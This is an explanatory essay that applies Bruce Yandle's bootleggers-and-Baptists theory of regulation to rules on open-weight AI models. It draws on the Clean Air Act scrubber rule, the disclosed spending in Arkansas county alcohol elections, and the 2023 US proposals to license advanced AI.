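# Bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions in the regulation of open AI models and computing power

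## The model and what it predicts about AI rules

A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition pairs two groups that want the same regulation for different reasons. The "Baptists" support it on moral or public-interest grounds, and the "bootleggers" are businesses that would make more money under it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle took the names from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for those laws because they opposed drinking, and illegal sellers of alcohol gained because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle and others have since applied the idea to clean-air rules, tobacco, trade agreements and health insurance.

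Since 2023, critics of AI regulation, notably the investor Marc Andreessen, have applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to artificial intelligence. They say the Baptists are people who warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and the bootleggers are companies that sell access to AI models and would profit from rules against competitors that give theirs away. Neither label is an accusation here. A bootlegger is a business that would gain financially from a restriction, whatever its motive for supporting it, so a company can be a bootlegger even if the executive running it sincerely fears the technology. A Baptist is a person or group that supports the restriction on moral or public-interest grounds and has no financial stake in it.

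The competitors who give their models away publish the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users can reach it only through the developer's or partner's service. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have released both kinds.

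People disagree sharply about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. Release widens access, so a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, a university can study its internals, and a start-up can build on it without paying a larger firm for every query. It also puts downward pressure on the prices of closed models. But once copies have spread, nobody can undo the release, and the developer cannot see what people do with the model, cut off a dangerous user or fix a flaw in every copy. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on how much harm a given model could help someone do, and the two sides disagree widely about that.

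### Why each group needs the other

Yandle developed his theory after a failed plan to educate regulators. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other departments. He expected officials not to understand costs, but many knew quite a bit of economics. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose expensive rules, and that some feared he would get those rules removed.

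He concluded that everyone involved was minimising their own costs. Regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave few chances for error. Regulators also have to keep legislators happy. Industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses. A carefully designed regulation can protect them while the public sees only its stated purpose.

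Bootleggers and Baptists want the same Sunday-closing law, but their shared interest is narrow. Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues stress in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists* (2007) that these laws ban Sunday sales but not Sunday drinking. A bootlegger can buy from a legal shop on Saturday and resell at a higher price on Sunday, when licensed shops are closed. A law against Sunday drinking would destroy that profit, so bootleggers would oppose it even though Baptists might welcome it. The two groups form a tacit coalition, meaning that they push for the same rule without coordinating or paying one another. Yandle and colleagues use this coalition to explain why Sunday-closing laws pass even where opponents of alcohol lack a majority.

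Yandle restated the claim more strongly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. Politicians need a reason they can give voters, and no legislator could defend a Sunday-closing law as a way to raise bootleggers' profits. They also need resources to win office and pass laws, and organised businesses with a direct stake are readier to supply them than moral campaigners are.

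Industries with public sympathy are an exception, because they can ask for help on their own behalf. Yandle and colleagues give the example of President George W. Bush, who in 2002 openly announced protection against steel imports as help for the American steel industry and its workers. They therefore reserve the word "bootlegger" for groups that cannot get open political support, a narrower definition than the one above. Many AI companies would not count as bootleggers under it, since politicians court them in public.

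Yandle offered his model as an addition to existing theories of regulation. The oldest, public-interest theory, holds that governments regulate to correct market failures. A more cynical school replaced it with the idea of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves all or part of the regulated industry instead of the public. But many interest groups try to capture a regulator, and capture theory could not predict which would succeed. George Stigler's economic theory of regulation, published in 1971, tried to predict this. Small groups with a large stake per member tend to organise better than a large public in which each person loses a little. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that no group gets everything it wants, because regulators must balance the political demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest.

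Yandle describes bootleggers and Baptists as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman that explains how public-interest arguments come to serve special interests. Much of the explanation lies with voters. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014), by the economist Adam Smith and Yandle, his grandfather, developed this side of the theory. According to a John Locke Foundation summary of the book, a typical voter loses too little from any one rule to make studying its details worthwhile, but still wants to know that the government is doing right. Moral advocates provide that assurance, and voters don't read the details.

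### Four forms of alliance, and the hidden subsidy

Smith and Yandle distinguish four ways in which the groups can interact. In the covert form there may be no separate Baptists, because the business itself adopts moral language. In a review of their book *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Sloboda (2017) gives the example of an industry that asks for trade barriers in the name of protecting consumers from shoddy imports. In the cooperative form, bootleggers support Baptist groups directly or join them in an open campaign. In the coordinated form, a political leader assembles the alliance, as President Clinton did when he brought the housing industry and home-ownership activists together to press for looser lending standards. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Political Entrepreneurs*, an article in The Independent Review, describes such brokers as generally holding these coalitions together.

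Accounts of the non-cooperative form differ. Mitch Kokai, writing in Carolina Journal, says the two groups pursue similar ends without working together, as in the tacit coalition of the Sunday-closing story. Sloboda describes one group splitting and one of its factions siding with the other group, as when firms with a new technology join activists against firms with an old one. Both versions could apply to AI, because the industry is divided over open release, and companies and safety advocates can ask for the same rule separately. Even well-documented cases are hard to classify. Sloboda lists the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance reform of 2010, under cooperation, while Kokai lists it under coordination.

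Each form of coalition calls for different evidence. Payments, joint campaigns and meetings convened by a government all leave records. The only evidence a tacit coalition leaves is that its members take parallel positions, so it is easier to allege and harder to disprove than the other forms.

Some participants fit neither label. Yandle and colleagues called them "televangelists", meaning people who make the Baptists' moral arguments and openly profit from doing so. Their example is the private lawyers who helped American states sue cigarette companies in the 1990s, zealously denounced tobacco, and earned more than $11 billion in fees from the settlement. A safety researcher who campaigns for AI rules while holding shares in a closed-model company would be in a similar position and would not count as a Baptist.

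Bootleggers can also secretly fund the Baptists. In *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, Shogren (1990) built a formal model of bootleggers who can pay for the Baptists' lobbying. He found that, except under a particular set of conditions, a bootlegger does best by paying them something. Both groups push for the same rule, so a bootlegger can profit by funding the Baptists, who are more believable. Shogren concluded that estimates of rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favour instead of production, may be too low because the subsidy hides part of it behind a "moral smoke screen".

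Shogren's result makes the theory harder to test against AI policy. If bootleggers have reason to hide their spending, a company's silence about a bill is weak evidence of whether it wants the bill. But if missing evidence can be explained as concealment, the theory will fit any case. The result is a good reason to look for grants from companies to advocates, but not to assume they exist.

### The scrubber rule

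The details of a rule reveal a coalition better than its aim does, and Yandle's best example is American air-pollution law of the 1970s. From 1971, a new coal-fired power plant could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, a unit of heat. According to Power Magazine's *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw*, its owner could comply by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust gas, or by burning low-sulfur coal. Much of the country's low-sulfur coal was in the West. Eastern and midwestern mines produced coal with far more sulfur, so a simple limit on emissions gave their customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

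Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, new plants now had to remove a percentage of the sulfur, whatever coal they burned. Suppose one coal would emit 1.2 pounds without treatment and another would emit 4. Under the ceiling alone, a plant that burns the cleaner coal needs no scrubber. Under a duty to remove 90%, a plant needs one with either coal. An owner who has already paid for the scrubber has little reason left to pay for cleaner coal from far away. The law's aim, cleaner air, stayed the same. The amendments also dealt with the use of locally available coal. *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977*, a legislative analysis, examined those provisions together with the new-plant standards.

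According to Yandle, eastern high-sulfur coal interests and most environmental groups celebrated the 1977 statute. Miners of western coal and electricity customers lost. The legal scholars Ackerman and Hassler called the Act a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in the subtitle of their 1981 book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. According to an article in the Cato Institute's archive, scrubbers made up $200 million of the $1 billion cost of a new 1,000-megawatt plant, and low-sulfur coal and other steps could generally achieve the same reduction in emissions much more cheaply.

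Owners of existing plants also gained an advantage, because their plants were exempt from the new-plant standards. A company had to buy scrubbers for a new plant but not for an old one, so it had good reason to keep the old one running. Plants that were near the end of their expected lives in 1970 stayed in service for decades.

Yandle's account simplifies the history. He wrote that the statute required scrubbers at every new coal plant. Smith and Randle (1981), in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a reply to an earlier article by Ackerman and Hassler, showed that the EPA proposed uniform 90% removal in 1978 but adopted a looser rule in 1979. The final rule let plants with low-sulfur coal remove a smaller share, accepted cheaper "dry" scrubbers, and named no technology. The EPA studies that Smith and Randle cite estimated that it would cost $48 billion in capital between 1983 and 2000, $34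 billion less than the proposal and $8 billion more than the 1971 standard. They projected national emissions in 1995 at 14% below the level expected under the 1971 standard. Environmental groups sued because they found the rule too lax, utilities sued because they found it too strict, and a federal appeals court upheld it in full.

Both authors had worked on the subject at the EPA, and Smith had managed one of the studies, so they were defending something close to their own work. Their correction still matters, because the rule promised real reductions in pollution and was not the pure giveaway that the popular version describes. It was, however, costly, and it favoured high-sulfur coal, since using low-sulfur coal was no longer enough to comply. Showing that a coalition supported a rule doesn't establish that the rule is bad.

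The model's distinction between a rule's aim and its means also applies to AI. Almost everyone favours "safe AI", and a legislature could pursue it through tests before release, licences, limits on computing power or duties that continue after release. Each choice favours different companies. In a passage on health reform quoted by Carolina Journal, Smith and Yandle made the general point that the vaguer a campaign's goals are, the more room bootleggers have to write the detailed rules.

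### Six predictions

These arguments yield six claims that a researcher can check against the record of any proposed rule:

1. Durable rules have both kinds of backer.
2. Firms that gain from a rule lobby or pay for it.
3. Those firms favour details that burden rivals, such as technology standards and exemptions for existing producers.
4. Moral advocates supply the public voice and watch enforcement.
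5. A rule with only one kind of backer usually fails.
6. A firm's support ends when its gain ends.

Prediction 1 is the weakest test on its own, because almost every rule makes somebody richer. Yandle remarked in 1999 that once people know the theory they find bootleggers and Baptists "everywhere". This is as much a warning as a boast, because finding a company that would profit from an AI law shows only that the law has a potential bootlegger.

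Prediction 2 could more easily prove false, because a firm that stands to gain from a rule may do nothing or may lobby against it. The best evidence for testing it is recorded spending, which *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, a study of Arkansas elections on alcohol sales, found in mandatory disclosure reports. For AI, the record includes lobbying disclosures, letters on particular bills and election spending.

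Yandle listed several clues for prediction 3: standards that specify a technology, stricter duties for new producers than for old ones, and "grandfather" clauses that exempt companies already in the market. A tobacco case closely resembles the dispute over AI. The parent company of the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban refillable "open system" e-cigarettes at a time when Reynolds made only closed ones. Even without detailed rules, a flat limit on what competitors can supply can be enough to help a company. When the government put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own, and its quarterly profit rose by 81%. A flat ban on releasing model weights could help closed-model companies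 in the same way.

Prediction 4 concerns enforcement because bootleggers need the rule to be enforced but would rather not be the ones to complain. Environmental groups unintentionally help established producers in this way when they sue polluters over technical violations. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* describes Baptists as able to win public support for a law but less effective than bootleggers at influencing its details. If that holds for AI, safety advocates should get their subject onto the agenda more often than they get their preferred text into the statute.

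The evidence for prediction 5 is lopsided. Smith and Yandle compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". A Cato Institute article that quotes the line adds that bootleggers alone will probably do better than Baptists alone. Smith's later Reason article on sweetened-drink taxes was headlined "Plenty of Baptists, But No Bootleggers", but Philadelphia has taxed such drinks since 2017. In a later restatement, also published by the Cato Institute, Yandle and co-authors claim only that durable regulation emerges "most often" when both groups support it. Prediction 5 includes the word "usually" to match this weaker claim, so one success by Baptists alone does not refute it, but repeated successes would.

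Prediction 6 comes from Yandle's 1983 discussion of deregulation. He argued that producers get rid of a protective rule when new technology, population shifts or changed costs make it a burden. AT&T's telephone monopoly was one of his examples. Microwave and satellite links opened markets that regulation barred the company from entering, and these came to look more profitable than the protected one. Producers keep supporting a rule while they gain from it. Susan Dudley, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), observed that companies which favour less regulation in general often resist the repeal of particular rules. The prediction helps separate motives that otherwise look alike, because a company that backs an AI rule out of conviction should keep backing it after the rule starts to hurt the company.

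Timing matters for all six. *E-Cigarette Regulation*, a critique in the Yale Journal on Regulation, faulted Yandle and three co-authors for claiming more than the facts supported. They had argued that tobacco companies and health groups together pushed the FDA towards harsh rules for e-cigarettes. The burdensome provision, a review of each new product before sale, dated from a 2009 statute, and the critique found no sign that anyone had e-cigarettes in mind when Congress wrote it. It also found no support for e-cigarette regulation in tobacco companies' comments on the later FDA rule, apart from comments on child safety and the Reynolds request. Cigarette makers and health groups had both wanted barriers to new tobacco products in general, so the theory fitted the statute but not the rule it was supposed to explain. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The fact that a law suits a company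 is poor evidence that the company brought it about, and a record of the company asking for the provision before it passed would be better evidence.

### How one duty falls on different developers

Prediction 3 depends on who bears the cost of a rule, which can depend heavily on how the rule is drafted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires every developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and that the tests cost $10 million regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $50 million. When a firm gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, economists call the advantage "raising rivals' costs."

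Even with a lighter relative burden, the large firm profits from the rule only if it earns back more than its own $10 million. If it keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales, it needs to win about $33 million of business from competitors to break even, which is two-thirds of the small firm's revenue. The large firm may well lose money on the rule if it has a single small rival, but if it has ten such rivals, with combined revenue of $500 million, it needs to win only about 7% of their business. So a claim that some AI company is a bootlegger should include an estimate of the sales that the rule would bring the company.

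A compute threshold can reverse this advantage. With a threshold, the rule applies only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. If the small firm's models stay below the threshold, it pays nothing, while the large firm still pays $10 million. A large developer that supports such a threshold is accepting a cost that its small competitors avoid, which counts against prediction 3 with respect to those competitors. The large developer may still gain in the longer run, because a small firm that grows past the threshold will have to pay the full $10 million at once.

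Whether the developers publish their weights starts to matter when the law also requires them to monitor how people use a model after release, or to recall the model if it proves dangerous.

| Invented firm | $10 million test for every developer | Same test, only above a compute threshold | Duty to monitor or recall after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, $20 billion revenue | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue | Can comply, at a cost |
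| Closed, $50 million revenue | 20% of revenue | Exempt | Can comply, at a cost |
| Open-weight, $20 billion revenue | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue | Cannot comply |
| Open-weight, $50 million revenue | 20% of revenue | Exempt | Cannot comply |

A closed developer can log requests, suspend accounts and switch the model off, but an open-weight developer gives up those powers when it releases the model. It can take down its own download page, but the copies on other people's machines keep working, and it can't recall them however much it spends. For the models it covers, the duty therefore amounts to a ban on open release for rich and poor companies alike.

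Few clauses would be more useful to a closed-model company. This clause is also the one that a safety advocate with no financial stake would be most likely to request, because the main objection to releasing powerful weights is that they can't be recalled. Its presence in a bill could therefore have come from either, and only the drafting history, lobbying records and companies' positions at the time can show who wanted it.

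## Alcohol elections in Arkansas, where the money is on record

The clearest test of the bootleggers-and-Baptists model comes from Arkansas, where about half of the 75 counties still banned alcohol sales in 2014 and residents can vote to lift a ban. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl studied these contests in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*. His bootleggers are legal businesses, mostly liquor stores just outside a "dry" county that would lose customers if shops opened inside it. The Los Angeles Times (2014) visited one such store on a county line, which had customers from some 60 miles away. Its owner said of a proposal to legalise sales statewide, "It'll hurt me." Horpedahl's Baptists are churches and religious groups of many denominations. Arkansas makes campaigns disclose their donors, so he could see who had paid rather than infer it from who stood to gain.

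### Why the fight is over the petition

In 1935, after national Prohibition ended, Arkansas made every county "wet" and let residents vote on going dry if 35% of registered voters signed a petition. According to Horpedahl's summary of his study, *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, no county held such a vote until the state's voters cut the requirement to 15% in 1942. Eighteen counties went dry in the next two years. The legislature raised the requirement to 30% in 1985 and to 38% in 1993, so bans that counties adopted when it was 15% are now harder to overturn.

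A petition this large nearly settles the election in advance. If 38% of registered voters sign and all of them vote yes, they form a majority at any turnout below 76%. Sharp County, for example, had 11,496 registered voters in 2008, so a petition needed 4,369 signatures. At 50% turnout, 2,875 votes would have won the election. Signers may still vote no, and some people help a petition only because they think voters should decide. Still, Horpedahl counted at least 21 attempts to legalise sales since 1993. Ten reached the ballot, and all ten passed.

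Opponents therefore gain little from advertising before the vote. They do better by challenging the signatures in court, which takes lawyers and investigators that churches can rarely afford on their own.

The disclosure rules cover this stage too. Under the version in force in 2024, published by the legal site Justia, a committee that raises or spends more than $500 on a local alcohol question must report to the Arkansas Ethics Commission. It must name everyone who gave $50 or more, with their employer and occupation, and list its spending by category. The rules don't count volunteer work or some messages from churches to their own members, so the reports cover liquor stores' donations more fully than churches' support. Horpedahl searched news reports and newsletters for other help that churches gave.

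### Sharp County in 2008 and 2012

In 2008 a group called Save Energy Reap Taxes tried to legalise alcohol sales in Sharp County, on the Missouri border. Two committees opposed it. In an article for the Cato Institute, Horpedahl reports that the Committee to Keep Sharp County Dry raised over $18,000, about $17,000 of it from churches in the county. The Committee to Oppose Alcohol in Sharp County raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and alcohol distributors in Missouri. This second committee stated in its registration papers that its purpose was to "disqualify" the question from the ballot. Together the two committees spent 94.5% of their budgets on legal fees.

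Morris Street, from the church-funded committee, and Yota Shaw, a local mother, filed separate lawsuits against the petition. Shaw said she had done it for her children. Her financial report listed $13,000 from Missouri alcohol businesses, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *SHARP COUNTY* (2008). When the newspaper asked whether those companies had approached her, she said she "probably shouldn't go into it." Street said he did not know Shaw and that she had filed 30 minutes before him. He also said he would have refused alcohol money even if nobody could find out.

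Sharp County thus had two forms of alliance. Street and the sellers were a tacit coalition, since they wanted the same ruling and, by his account, had no contact. Shaw had moral reasons and also had the sellers' money, which is closer to the hidden subsidy in Shogren's model. Without the disclosure reports, she would have looked like a worried parent with no funding from the sellers.

The judge combined the two suits and struck out 461 of the 4,620 signatures that the county clerk had certified, which left the petition 210 short. The petition lost 222 signatures because one canvasser had signed most of her sworn statements before taking them to the notary. It lost another 238 because the judge found evidence on 23 pages that one person had signed for others. The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld the decision in *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008).

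The petition had 251 signatures to spare, so it would have survived either fault alone. The finding about shared handwriting rested partly on an expert witness whom Shaw's side apparently hired. Together, these facts are good evidence that the sellers' money affected the result. But the faults were real, and the canvasser herself admitted that some people had signed for others. A properly collected petition would probably have reached the ballot whatever the sellers spent.

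In 2012 the sellers formed no committee. A new church group raised about $11,000, spent over three-quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost the vote. Horpedahl treats the contrast with 2008 as support for the model, though he admits he doesn't know why the sellers stayed away.

The sellers may have stayed away in 2012 because the petition was sound and their money would not have stopped it, a possibility that weakens his inference. After the 2008 defeat, the treasurer of the legalisation group told the Democrat-Gazette that it would not repeat the notary mistake and would put each signature on its own page, so that one bad signature could no longer void a whole sheet. If the organisers did this in 2012, the sellers had less to attack in court and less reason to pay for lawyers.

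### The wider pattern

Horpedahl found a similar relationship between seller money and results in other counties.

| County and year | Reported money against legalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | Under $2,000, from individuals | Legalised |
| Sharp, 2008 | About $56,000 from sellers and $18,000 mainly from churches | Kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | About $11,000, from churches | Legalised |
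| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 from liquor stores | Never reached the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 from liquor stores | Never reached the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 from sellers | Legalised |
| Johnson, 2016 | Over $300,000 from sellers | Petition failed |

Eleven counties legalised sales after the 2006 change in Marion County, two of them in 2020. Saline was the only one where sellers funded a large campaign against legalisation, and supporters there raised over $700,000, mostly from Walmart. The model gives little guidance on contests where a bigger business on the other side outspends the bootleggers.

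Religious leaders often spoke publicly for the side that liquor sellers funded. In Craighead County, liquor stores in two neighbouring counties paid for the registered opposition, but the local television station interviewed the director of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group. He or she called the people collecting signatures "greedy carpet baggers." In Faulkner County, the local newspaper spoke to the president of a Baptist college. Neither outlet mentioned the stores' donations. Open alliances were rarer, but in Jacksonville a pastor who had failed to raise money from churches turned to nearby liquor stores and said so publicly.

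In 2014, opponents of statewide legalisation said they were defending local control. Horpedahl replies that most of the money spent to keep counties dry comes from outside those counties. In *A Spirited Revolution*, a law review note that calls for reform, Harper (2016) similarly argues that alcohol elections have become a way to protect existing sellers.

Newton County fits the pattern less well. In 2014 a pastor there announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed a legalisation petition. He said this would let people check for forged signatures, though it may also have shamed some people out of signing. The petition failed, and neither side had registered a committee, so there is no sign of money from alcohol sellers. The same pastor had displayed names in neighbouring Boone County in 2010, and that petition succeeded. At most, Newton is one case of churches winning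 without the sellers' help.

### What the comparison can establish

Sellers choose which campaigns to fund. A store owner deciding whether to give $10,000 will consider how much business the store would lose and how likely the campaign is to win. If sellers mostly give where they expect to win, petitions will fail more often in counties with seller money even if the money itself has little effect. Saline shows that sellers sometimes misjudge their chances or give money even when they expect to lose, but one case isn't enough to estimate how large this selection effect is.

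Geography also makes the comparison harder. Horpedahl notes that some dry counties are surrounded by other dry counties, so no liquor store is close enough to have a stake in the outcome. Their residents also have to drive further to buy alcohol, which may make them keener on legalisation. The 21 attempts, some of them repeats in the same county, are too few to separate the effect of seller money from the effect of distance.

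The comparison is also one-sided, because religious opposition hardly varies. Horpedahl found churches helping in almost every case, which is unsurprising in a state where 39% of people are Baptists. He could therefore compare churches with and without seller money, but not sellers with and without church support. This makes the Arkansas evidence much stronger for the claim that moral campaigners need money than for the claim that businesses need moral campaigners.

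Larger statistical studies confirm that commercial interests shape alcohol law, though they don't test the alliance. Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017), in *The politics of beer*, analysed the votes in Congress that legalised weak beer in March 1933, while national Prohibition was still in force. They measured each state's brewing interests by breweries per head in 1914, breweries per head in 1932, and beer output per head in 1914. On all three measures, senators from states with more brewing were more likely to vote for the bill, after allowing for party, ideology, Franklin Roosevelt's share of the state's vote and other factors. House delegations showed the same pattern on the two brewery counts. States with more brewing interests also legalised beer sooner once federal law allowed it.

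Poelmans and colleagues found no sign that voters' preferences mattered, but they had to measure those preferences by support for Roosevelt, a crude guide to what people thought about beer. States with many breweries may simply have had many beer drinkers. The brewers also opposed the temperance churches, so the study can show the influence of business interests but not what happens when business and churches want the same law.

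A second study, *Factors influencing the timing and type of state-level alcohol prohibitions* (Poelmans, Dove and colleagues, 2022), looked more directly at religion, following state alcohol laws over the 70 years before national Prohibition. Employment in breweries and distilleries and the amount of barley grown affected which laws a state had. States were more likely to ban alcohol if they had more members of "dry" Christian denominations or if their neighbours had bans. If sellers in wet states had been the main force keeping their neighbours dry, one would expect bans to be more likely in states with wet neighbours, although states copying one another could hide such an effect.

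Using the same data, Poelmans and Taylor (2022) report in *Adjusting the Lights* that local alcohol bans tended to replace statewide bans rather than lead to them. Legislatures that rejected a statewide ban often compromised by letting towns and counties decide. This put legal sellers next to dry areas and let them profit from their neighbours' bans. The Arkansas sellers may have gained their interest in defending such bans this way.

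### Could Arkansas have refuted the model?

Critics object that the model fits almost any coalition after the fact, since it allows for hidden bootleggers and for businesses that make the moral case themselves. Writers have used it to explain rules on trucking, genetically modified crops and blood donation. Even statistical work can apply the label loosely. In a study of methamphetamine laboratories in Kentucky, Fernandez, Gohmann and Pinkston (2015) found that the Baptist share of a county's population influenced whether it banned alcohol, and called this consistent with "bootleggers and Baptists." But Baptists would probably influence alcohol bans even if the model were wrong, and the finding provides no evidence about bootleggers.

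Horpedahl's study is less open to this objection because several results could have gone against him. The disclosure reports might have shown no seller money, which would have been strong evidence against prediction 2, that firms lobby or pay for rules they gain from. Churches might have regularly blocked petitions without sellers, contrary to prediction 5, that a rule with only one kind of backer usually fails. Reporters might have quoted store owners as often as pastors, contrary to the part of prediction 4 about the public voice. On the whole, none of this happened, though Newton County is a doubtful exception.

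The other three predictions faced no real test. Nearly all the bans had church support and many had sellers nearby, so finding both kinds of backer (prediction 1) was easy. There were also more dry counties than recorded attempts to legalise, and many bans seem to have lasted because nobody seriously challenged them. The votes were on whether to allow sales at all, which left sellers little room to shape the details (prediction 3). Prediction 6, that a firm's support ends when its gain ends, could explain why the sellers dropped out of the fight in Sharp County. Horpedahl reasons that they must no longer have seen a fight as in their interest, but his only evidence for that explanation is their absence. Sales records from stores near the county line, before and after 2008, could have settled the question.

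To test the bootleggers-and-Baptists model as well on AI as on Arkansas alcohol elections, researchers would need to know who paid whom, how much, and for or against which bill, including payments to advocacy groups and think tanks as well as election spending. They would need several places that considered similar rules, some with heavy lobbying by closed-model companies and some without. They would also have to count failed bills, since a list of enacted laws leaves out most of the cases that could prove the bootleggers-and-Baptists model wrong. American states come closest to providing this variation, but the same few companies operate in all of them and legislators copy one another's bills, so fifty states would supply far fewer than fifty independent tests. Researchers would also have to estimate each company's gain from a rule before looking at which side it took. A map of liquor stores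 gives a rough estimate in Arkansas, but for AI they would have to forecast how many customers would switch from open-weight to closed models.

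## The 2023 proposals to license advanced AI

People began applying the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI policy during a dispute over licensing. Under a licensing system, a developer needs an agency's permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. The threshold can be an amount of computation or a list of abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Most regulation lets a company act first and answer for the results later, but a licensing agency can refuse permission in advance and can shut a business down by revoking its licence. An established company could gain a lot from such a barrier, and people who fear irreversible harm would want it regardless of who profited.

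### What OpenAI and Microsoft asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. He told another senator that the models of the time did not need licences, which were meant for the much more powerful systems he expected later.

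Altman also wanted a lighter framework for start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community working below a set threshold. He thought a compute threshold would be easiest to set, and the agency could raise or lower it as training methods improved. But he preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities, such as persuading or manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not.

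Under prediction 3, a bootlegger would ask for nearly the opposite, but the exemption had limits. Altman grouped open-source projects with small firms and never said what should happen to an open model above the threshold. Meta, a large and wealthy company, was the most likely to build one. A threshold based on abilities would also protect small developers only for a while. As training gets cheaper, start-ups will eventually build models as capable as the leaders' current ones, and would then need a licence.

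Critics can also cite two other remarks by Altman. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to make the most advanced models, Altman saw "benefits and danger" and said one benefit was that the government would have fewer developers to watch. He also offered to send Kennedy names of people qualified to run the new agency. Altman told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry who sat beside him, vouched for his sincerity. Those statements matter for judging Altman personally, but OpenAI would have gained from a barrier to competitors whatever his motives were.

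Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold access to its models. Nine days after the hearing, it published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023). According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, the plan included licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, described a version Microsoft wrote for India. Under that version, developers would need a licence to deploy a highly capable model and would have to run it in a licensed data centre with safety monitoring after deployment.

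Users can run a downloadable model wherever they choose, so the data-centre condition would rule out open release of any model it covered. Microsoft is also one of the world's largest data-centre operators. This condition comes closer than any other company proposal from 2023 to the self-serving detail that prediction 3 describes.

The big companies did not all agree. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness in May, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said she didn't think so, though she said some models might "potentially" need a licence.

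### The advocates and the two senators

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was the witness closest to a Baptist. He had founded AI companies, but he testified as an independent scientist. He asked for a safety review, modelled on the FDA's approval of drugs, before any system reached about a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and have "authority to call things back". Open-weight developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so this second request would have hurt open release more than anything Altman proposed at the hearing.

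Other people with no AI models to sell backed licensing. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a body to license AI software. Daniel Colson, who directed an AI policy institute, said safety advocates' most important policy aims included licences for training and deployment, liability for harms, and limits on international transfers, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*.

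The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the most detailed request. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) called for licences for models like GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, and a fast track for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as software for forecasting demand. It also proposed that the licensing agency examine which parts of a model a developer planned to share, and with whom, which would have given the agency a say over every open release of a licensed model.

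On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic and Republican senators who had led the May hearing, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's LLaMA model. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers in February, and copies had soon appeared on file-sharing sites. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023). They warned that open models "will always be available to bad actors" (quoted in MediaPost, *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*).

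Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called the letter a threat to open source. He said officials dislike open models because they are harder to control, and some sellers of closed software would prefer not to compete with them. His claim about sellers concerns motive, and nothing on record shows that OpenAI or Microsoft asked for the letter. At the hearing three weeks earlier, Altman had called the open-source community's work "amazing".

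In May, Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and that he would rather let injured people sue. Yet by June his own principles for legislation, in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, included a licence for those working on generative AI models, with no exception for small developers in that item.

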